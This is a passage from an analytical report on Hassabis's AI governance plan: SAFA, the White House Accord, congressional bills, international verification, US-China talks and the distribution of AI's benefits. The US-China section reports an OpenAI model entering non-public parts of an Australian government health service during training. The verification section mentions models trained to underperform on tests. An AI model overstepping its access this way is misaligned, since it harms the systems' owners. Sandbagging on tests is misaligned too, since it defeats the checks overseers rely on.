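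Hassabis would also apply the scheme to open-weight models, but they are harder to fit into it because the fifth step in Heron's review would not work for downloaded copies. Thomas suggests a public register of open models that have passed. American companies could use only the open models on the register, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This might control which models a bank or hospital runs, but it would not stop a criminal from running others at home.

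Foreign developers would have to pass the tests if they wanted American customers. Kahn thinks other countries might then rely on the results, much as many already rely on American drug approvals. But a government building a model for its own army doesn't need to sell it in the United States, so the body couldn't make that government take the tests.

### The standards body without a government

The White House took up the idea. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC would be an awkward supervisor because, despite its long experience of overseeing private regulators, it lacks the expertise to judge biological or cyber threats. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead.

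The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's summary of reporting by The Information, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic move to set up an AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year"). Officials had already drafted an executive order, but the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

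The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and credited Hassabis with the idea. By late September the companies had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

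SAFA would decide which models need evaluation, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The planners had not yet contacted everyone on their list. They didn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to face the first evaluations.

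Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. The person told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies to appear to be responding to risks.

Government oversight gives FINRA its force. Congress requires brokers to join it, so expulsion is a serious punishment, but an AI company could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. Thomas suggests that government departments could change that by buying only from companies that meet approved standards.

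Antitrust law also makes this difficult because it restricts agreements between competitors. Three companies would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing to delay their products. Thomas thinks a permanent body would need an exemption from Congress, though the president could sponsor a temporary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The slowdown power may therefore be the hardest part of Hassabis's plan to carry out without the government.

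### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

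Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted the earlier plan, joined the Accord, probably because it asked for less. The Accord didn't create a common test or give anyone the power to stop a release, though the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC and so once supervised FINRA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

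| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team, an outside auditor under contract, and a published timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Bond issuers similarly paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave many bad bonds excellent ratings. The Council on Foreign Relations had made the same comparison in July to warn about industry-funded testing.

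An auditor also needs a standard to check against, and under the Accord each company is to have its own internal standards. One company might require a month of testing for biological risks and another a week, and both could pass their audits. If SAFA launches, it could help by setting common standards and deciding who is qualified to audit. Together, the Accord and SAFA might then do some of what Hassabis wanted from one organisation, though still without a government supervisor.

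### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, as Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so they are closer to Amodei's agency than to Hassabis's private body. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

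Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is very close to the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, except that officials would make the decision.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. It would also let the government impose a slowdown by limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow, whereas Hassabis described only a body that could coordinate one. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, only a few months before the period in which Hassabis now expects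 AGI.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its current term ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The draft SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter.

### How much of the plan survived

| What Hassabis proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards body under government oversight | Not created; three labs were planning one without oversight |
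| Benchmarks to define frontier models | Planned for SAFA |
| Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | CAISI did some testing, with no common period |
| Required pass for the US market | Not adopted; the MONITOR Act would require approval |
| Quarterly updates and held-out tests | No common system |
| Outside auditors | Six companies due to hire them by 31 December |
| Coordinated slowdown | No mechanism; the SAFE AI Act would allow limits |

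Outside auditors are the only part of the plan with a firm date. Hassabis had given them a supporting role, and Bengio and Amodei had also asked for outside checks, so he can't take all the credit for them. His influence is clearest on SAFA, because OpenAI publicly traced the idea to his proposal.

Hassabis told Axios in July that "months" would be enough to set up the body. That timeline was possible for a voluntary organisation, since the companies already had money and testers, and SAFA might still open close to his deadline. It was much less realistic for a regulator with legal powers, which would need legislation from Congress. At Stanford he had complained that regulation was too slow for AI, and the part of his plan that depended on legislation had made the least progress.

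## Could governments coordinate across borders?

Governments could probably coordinate on the largest AI projects, because each one needs tens of thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count. Controlling finished models would be much harder, since anyone with a copy can make another. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its companies could build.

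Only The Stanford Daily reported that Hassabis wanted more international coordination on regulation "within the next five to 10 years". His words in McDowell's transcript are weaker. After describing the race between the United States and China, he said he still hoped for "some cooperation and coordination between", then broke off and talked about the heads of the labs. The next word may have been "countries" or "companies".

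The reported period for coordination, five to ten years from the talk, runs from May 2031 to May 2036, but Hassabis told Levin to expect AGI between 2029 and 2031. An agreement reached in May 2031 or later would probably come too late to affect how anyone built the first AGI. He may have meant that coordination should start now and grow throughout the period.

The reporter may also have attached the number to the wrong event, because "five to ten years" had long been Hassabis's usual estimate for when AGI would arrive. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that international standards and cooperation kept him up at night, and moments later that AGI was perhaps "five to 10 years out". If he said something similar at Stanford, he meant that governments had five to ten years to coordinate before AGI arrived.

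### From a world body to an American one

Hassabis had been comparing AI with climate change and nuclear weapons since at least 2023. That July, a paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, summarised in DeepMind's *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, considered several kinds of international body. In October, Hassabis told The Guardian that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for them. A version of CERN for AI safety research would come next, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He said the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and could not risk the same delay with AI.

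In the spring of 2025, Hassabis was still calling for the research centre and the inspectorate, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025), but he had begun to doubt that governments would cooperate. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on AI that about 60 countries supported. Hassabis told Axios that rules had to be international, or nations would compete. "Just look at climate," he added. "There seems to be less cooperation." In June he called an international agreement "difficult" given current geopolitics, according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*. Fortune (2026) reported a month before the Stanford talk that he had made the same complaint at his London event with Mallaby.

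At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to join. "I think so," he answered (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). That condition is very hard to meet, since it covers Chinese companies too.

In his July essay, Hassabis no longer waited for every country to agree. He proposed that the United States create a standards body first, with a framework that would ideally "spur the international community to reach a consensus". Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* noted that his proposal followed "Plan A", a blueprint by other researchers that calls for international coordination to delay superintelligence. Plan A depends on countries agreeing, whereas Hassabis thinks American regulation might lead to agreement later. His approach is easier to start, but the rivalry between nations that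 worried him in Paris would continue in the meantime.

### How inspectors count bomb material

The Stanford Daily did not report what lesson Hassabis drew from nuclear weapons or climate change. The nuclear case is more encouraging than the climate one because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and possible to measure.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Raising that share to weapons grade takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors and has to be chemically separated from the used fuel. The IAEA estimates that a country could make one bomb from roughly 8 kg of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing roughly 25 kg of uranium-235.

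Its inspectors check a plant's stock much as an auditor checks a shop's:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg, it should have 190 kg left. If inspectors measure 187 kg, they have to explain the 3 kg difference. They use cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits, and dust samples can reveal undeclared enrichment.

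Even this system has gaps. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could lose 80 kg without noticing, enough for ten bombs. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspection can give other governments a warning, but they still have to decide how to respond.

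It also took a long time to arrange. The treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear explosion. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only in 1988. If Hassabis is right about AGI, governments would have to do something comparable in three to five years.

### Why climate agreements are weak

Climate change is harder because each country pays for its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a country that suffers 2% of the world's climate damage spends $1 billion on cuts that prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide. It would get only $200 million of that benefit, so it would lose $800 million even though the world as a whole gained $9 billion. Nearly 200 governments face some version of this choice, and nobody can force them to pay.

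The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets. Canada missed its target by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and its compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

But some global environmental agreements have succeeded. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so countries gained more by joining than by staying out.

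Hassabis told Perrigo that he didn't expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough, and that new technology, including AI, would have to solve the problem. He called AI "almost like the cavalry". If governments fail to agree about AI itself, it is hard to see what could make up for that failure.

### What AI shares with each

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
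| What inspectors can count | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Emissions, mostly from records of fuel use | Advanced chips and large data centres |
| Who has to agree | Nine nuclear-armed states, and others able to build a bomb | Nearly 200 countries | Mainly the United States and China at first |
| How it spreads | Slowly, through factories and trained staff | Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere | Almost instantly, once someone releases a model's parameters |
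| Cost of restraint | Mostly military | Spread across the whole economy | Military and commercial |

AI is most like a nuclear programme while a model is still in training. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of those chips. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they would use about 40 megawatts, enough for some 35,000 American homes. A company can't easily hide an operation that large from satellites or its electricity supplier.

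The resemblance largely ends once the model is finished. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive and is easy to copy. Hassabis told Perrigo that he wanted international standards because developers in any country can distribute a system worldwide. AI inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before a model is released.

AI resembles climate change mainly because restricting either can hurt the civilian economy. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces loses money when a government gives up nuclear weapons, but a government that limits AI may hold back its hospitals and software companies as well as its army. However, AI has fewer important producers than greenhouse gases do, so the Montreal Protocol is a better model than the Paris Agreement, at least until many more countries can train frontier models.

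### What an AI agreement could verify

Inspectors could already verify that a declared data centre exists, roughly how much power it uses and how many advanced chips it contains. They could also compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. But chips go missing more easily than plutonium. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as H100s, they would be enough for four of the training runs described above at the same time.

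It is harder to verify what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works something like a tax audit:

1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves its parameters and records the data and settings used.
2. Inspectors choose some stretches of the training at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the repeated stretches produce the saved parameters, the developer's account of the training is probably true.

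Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the run. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, checking 300 stretches at random would catch at least one false one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But the method works only on chips the inspectors know about, and the developer would want to be sure the inspectors weren't taking its trade secrets.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification that states could eventually combine. Some use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A government that defeated one approach might still be caught by another. But Baker and his colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

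Better training methods could make any chip-based limit outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that such methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 30,000 chips now would need about 830 in two years. A limit of 10^26 calculations would already miss some frontier models, as Anthropic's figures show.

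Governments could respond by inspecting smaller clusters. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a treaty covering any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Such a rule would apply to many universities and ordinary companies, and a cheating government could hide 16 chips in a small room.

Shared tests would avoid some of these problems because they measure the finished model's abilities. Two governments can run the same biology test on the same model and compare results. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would change if anyone altered the parameters. Neither the test nor the fingerprint would show whether the company served customers with that file, kept a stronger model for its own use, or had trained the model to do badly on the test. Inspectors also can't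 count the copies of an open-weight model.

### The summits and the United Nations

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with only voluntary commitments. Hassabis asked for smart regulation there, while Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

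That month the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't write rules, so it is close to the IPCC-style body that Hassabis had wanted governments to start with. The Assembly had also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. These bodies can help smaller countries learn about the risks, but they have no access to the labs' unreleased models.

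A network of national AI institutes does more technical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in 2024. Their testers have run joint exercises to find out why the same model can get different results in different countries or languages. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network could supply the common tests an agreement would need, but China is not a member.

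### Washington and Beijing

The most important progress came from direct talks between the US and China. They discussed AI in July, and during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts could stabilize relations.

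The White House said the U.S. and China would meet by November for talks it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

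A week after Bessent spoke, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what counted as a serious incident, or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out these gaps and noted that China's public summary didn't mention testing models before release. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

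A recent accident shows how that could happen. In June, during an internal training exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, a prompt message from Washington might have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, but Chinese officials would have had to be willing to receive it. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American pilots shot down a Chinese balloon.

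Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to inspect, because a person who has five seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision, and photographs of the weapon would not show how little that person contributed.

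### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

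Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in the July talks as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

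The disagreement bears on a slowdown as well as on intellectual property. If the official is right, a slowdown by American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have less to copy. The United States would risk less by holding back than supporters of the race suppose. If distillation is only a modest help, Chinese labs could keep going and catch up. Either way, distillation is a problem for inspectors, because it lets a company gain abilities without a correspondingly large training run, and the company's questions to another lab's model can look like ordinary use by thousands of customers.

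The two governments agreed on the incident channel that same month despite the accusation, which is some evidence that they can cooperate on accidents while they fight over trade secrets. But the accusation may still make Chinese companies more reluctant to show American testers anything.

### A standard that starts in America

Hassabis has a reasonable case for starting with the United States, which has most of the frontier labs and a market that foreign companies want to reach. A small group of countries can also set a standard that later spreads. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. China joined in 2007, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of places that fall short. Many of them meet the standards more fully in their laws than in practice, but the G7 would probably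 have waited much longer for a treaty that every country had helped to write.

Access to the American market has less influence on a Chinese lab that sells mainly at home, and almost none on one that gives its models away. Allies may not copy the rules either. The European Union has had its own legal obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025, so Hassabis's standard would have to fit with them.

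China is likely to object because a Chinese company would have to give its best model, before releasing it, to the US National Laboratories helping with the tests, some of which also design America's nuclear weapons. Washington probably wouldn't let an American company do the same for China. China has called for a global AI organisation that is open to all countries and not led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

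The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is a discouraging precedent. It would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, and America would eventually have given up its bombs. But the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections first, while the Americans were still armed. It refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. China could similarly see an American standard as a rule that locks in its rival's lead. Bessent gave it some reason to think so in November, when he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

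These objections mostly concern who gets to hold the models, so a standard could avoid some of them if countries shared tests rather than models. Each country would test its own companies' models by agreed methods, then exchange the results. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting its results honestly, but each would know that the other was testing for the same dangers. They could add inspections later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles.

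This is less than Hassabis asked for in 2023 but close to what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published definition of a serious incident would be a modest result for that meeting, but the warning channel won't be much use without one.

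## How would the benefits reach everyone?

Scientists worldwide could use AlphaFold's predictions because Google gave them away, and Hassabis treats that as a model for sharing what AI produces. The model works well for knowledge, which costs almost nothing to copy, but it does much less for people who lose their salaries to automation. At Stanford, Hassabis said that society needed "answers now" about how everyone would benefit, but he offered none on incomes. Economists at his laboratory have since compared some possible answers to the income question.

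### American opinion

Levin told Hassabis that Americans view AI very negatively, perhaps more so than people elsewhere, and polls support this. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 surveys, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and about one in ten were more excited than concerned. In South Korea, 16% were mainly concerned, though most of the others had mixed feelings.

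Hassabis contrasted the United States with India, where he thought young people saw AI as an opportunity. He attributed Americans' more negative view to overconfident executives and too few proven benefits. The second explanation has a weakness, because Americans are much more pessimistic about AI's economic stakes than about its use in scientific research, health care and education, according to Brookings. More breakthroughs like AlphaFold, or even a cure for cancer, would therefore mostly improve opinion where it is already best, and would not settle disputes over who benefits financially. To explain the economic pessimism, Brookings points to headlines such as Meta's announcement in March of 700 layoffs and a pay scheme that could give six executives nearly $1 billion a year.

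Most Americans do not expect a catastrophe from AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how AI would affect the economy. Views varied widely, but the median answers fitted a scenario in which, by 2030, AI raises GDP by 8% and cuts employment in cognitive work by 4%. People who expect the country to get richer while some office workers lose their jobs can understand the technology and still reasonably dislike the prospect.

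### Why AlphaFold was easy to give away

AlphaFold could predict a protein's structure in seconds, so DeepMind ran it on nearly every known protein. That produced more than 1,300 predicted structures for each one biologists had worked out in the laboratory. The European Bioinformatics Institute, near Cambridge, put all the predictions in a free database that is about as easy to search as Google. Each prediction includes a confidence score for every part of the protein, so biologists know which parts to trust.

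Hassabis gave Levin two main reasons for not charging for AlphaFold. The first was that one company could explore only a small part of what the structures made possible. By his count, three million researchers in 190 countries now use them. The second was that DeepMind owed something to the field, because it had trained AlphaFold on structures that other scientists had published. In McDowell's transcript, he says the three million use AlphaFold "pretty much every day", which is hard to believe. DeepMind's figure of three million, published in 2025, included everyone who had used it, more than a million of them in low- and middle-income countries.

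According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis's more general rule is that the "fundamental science layer" should stay free and companies should make their money further downstream, in drug discovery. DeepMind has roughly followed this rule, but the free part has shrunk as the science has moved closer to drugs. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible medicines. DeepMind withheld the code until November, after many scientists had protested, and then allowed only non-commercial use. In February 2026 Isomorphic described a more accurate system but kept it private.

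Protein folding had a clear objective and a public database to learn from, although Hassabis called its 150,000 or so structures "a very small amount of data" for machine learning. Scientific problems that lack either may be harder to solve. Sharing the results may also be harder. Google could publish 200 million predicted structures once for everyone to use, but every hour of an AI agent's work needs chips and electricity. Google could not afford to give every family in the world a full-time AI lawyer, so people's access to that kind of help would depend on their income or on somebody else paying.

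### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic had no approved drug in late 2026. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he had moved the date to the end of 2026. Most of the wait comes after a company starts its first trial, because researchers must then watch how patients respond.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he hoped to cut drug discovery from years to months. Suppose discovery and animal testing take five years, and human trials and approval take eight. If AI reduced the first part to three months, a new drug would still take more than eight years, down from thirteen.

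Hassabis also wants to reduce the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, perhaps single millions. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If each drug costs an average of $50 million to test, trials cost $500 million for every drug that succeeds, even if discovery is free. If half succeeded, that figure would fall to $100 million. The savings he wants therefore depend more on designing drugs that work than on designing them quickly.

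He told Arinze, the business student who had asked about Africa, that with costs that low, Isomorphic could earn its profits from diseases of rich countries and develop other cures without needing a return. There is some precedent for developing such drugs cheaply. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit in Geneva that has worked with DeepMind, spent roughly €55 million developing fexinidazole, the first sleeping sickness treatment taken entirely as pills. Its researchers had found the compound among drugs that a company abandoned in the 1980s.

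But Arinze had also asked about places with little infrastructure for delivering treatment, and Hassabis answered mostly about research. The history of HIV drugs shows why delivery matters. Doctors had an effective combination of drugs by 1996, but it cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. Millions of Africans died in those years and later, although the drugs worked and were cheap to make. Governments and donors still had to settle patent disputes and pay for clinics. Isomorphic could help by promising now to license its drugs cheaply in poor countries, which would be more reliable than hoping future profits will allow it to be generous.

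### Keynes's grandchildren

Hassabis looks beyond medicine to a post-scarcity world, and told the students it would need a thinker like Keynes. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or major population growth. He thought people would then have solved "the economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on, and that a 15-hour working week might satisfy their remaining wish to work.

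He was right about income, even though there was a world war and the population grew a great deal. Output per person is now four to five times its 1930 level in Britain and about six times in the United States. He was wrong about working hours. Full-time British workers' hours have fallen only from about 48 a week to about 37, although they also have longer holidays and retirements.

A British worker could now match the average living standard of 1930 by working little more than one day a week. Hardly anyone does, partly because people want things that were rare or didn't exist in 1930, such as central heating and antibiotics, and partly because landlords and employers make it difficult to live on one day's pay. Keynes also thought people might never satisfy the needs they meet by feeling superior to their neighbours, which he distinguished from needs they feel whatever their neighbours have.

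Keynes said little about who would receive the new income. In the United States, typical workers' pay has grown more slowly than output per hour since the 1970s, so average income can rise as Keynes predicted while many people gain much less than the average. The same could happen with the gains Hassabis expects, because he also starts from a very large total and leaves others to work out how to distribute it.

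### Scarcity and zero-sum economies

Hassabis told the students that AGI could create a "non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence". In a zero-sum situation, one person can gain only what another loses. Economies in general have never worked that way, since both sides can gain from trade.

Trade can leave two countries with more of every good, even if one of them is better at making everything. In the economist David Ricardo's 1817 example, a given quantity of cloth takes the yearly work of 100 people in England or 90 in Portugal, and a given quantity of wine takes 120 people in England or 80 in Portugal. If each country makes one unit of both, they produce two units of cloth and two of wine in total. If England's 220 workers make only cloth and Portugal's 170 make only wine, they produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. Economic growth also increases the total, on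 a larger scale, and most people alive today are richer than their ancestors without having taken the difference from anybody.

Hassabis seems to treat scarcity and zero-sum competition as the same thing. Scarcity only means that people can't have everything at once, and scarce economies are full of deals that help both sides. And some contests would stay zero-sum even after AI had made most goods cheap. If two families want the same house by the sea and both become ten times richer, both can bid ten times as much, but only one can have the house. Competition for status would also stay zero-sum, as would competition for attention, because people would still have the same number of hours in a day.

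Hassabis expects people to reach the resources of the solar system, perhaps within 10 to 30 years. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost over $1 billion and brought back about 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023, which is nearly $10 million a gram. AGI might greatly reduce that cost, but people will still have to choose how to use limited land, metal and electricity for a long time.

He has a better argument for a new economic system, which is that most people live by selling their labour. If machines could do nearly all of it more cheaply, the ordinary theory of prices would still apply, but wages would no longer give most people a share of what the economy produced. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15% a year. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive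 workers is unemployed.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of GDP falls, if GDP grows enough. With those figures, total pay would be unchanged if GDP were a third larger, which would take just over two years at 15% annual growth. Even if total pay rose, the workers who lost their jobs might gain nothing.

### Young workers in 2026

By late 2026, nothing like the extreme scenario had happened, let alone the viral prediction about the last generation to need jobs, which was wrongly attributed to Hassabis. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote that the wider economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what AI agents could do. The clearest signs of trouble are among people starting their careers, but even there the evidence is mixed.

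"No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), by Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reports the largest gap, with employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

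The French findings are more compatible than they might seem. A firm of 100 people might replace the ten who leave each year with ten beginners. If it hires only eight, youth hiring falls by 20% but total employment falls by just 2%. Because the firm has dismissed nobody, the change would not show up in a study of layoffs.

The Canadian result is the best reason to doubt that AI explains most of the decline. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates sharply, and firms that are short of money often stop hiring beginners first. The Stanford and French researchers reduced this problem by comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones. Some of it remains, because software companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. AI has probably reduced openings for some young people, but 19% overstates its effect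 if other causes affected the same jobs.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects the number of jobs or the structure of markets, so pay may be a better early sign than employment. He bases this on Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, which separates agents' competence at individual skills from their ability to coordinate with one another. Companies usually stop growing when managing more people becomes harder than buying the work from outside. Agents that coordinated very well could remove that limit and let companies grow much larger, the opposite of the shift to small ventures Hassabis guessed at. If the mechanism his colleagues describe proves stronger, the gains could go to fewer people, and plans for sharing them would matter more.

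### Sharing the money

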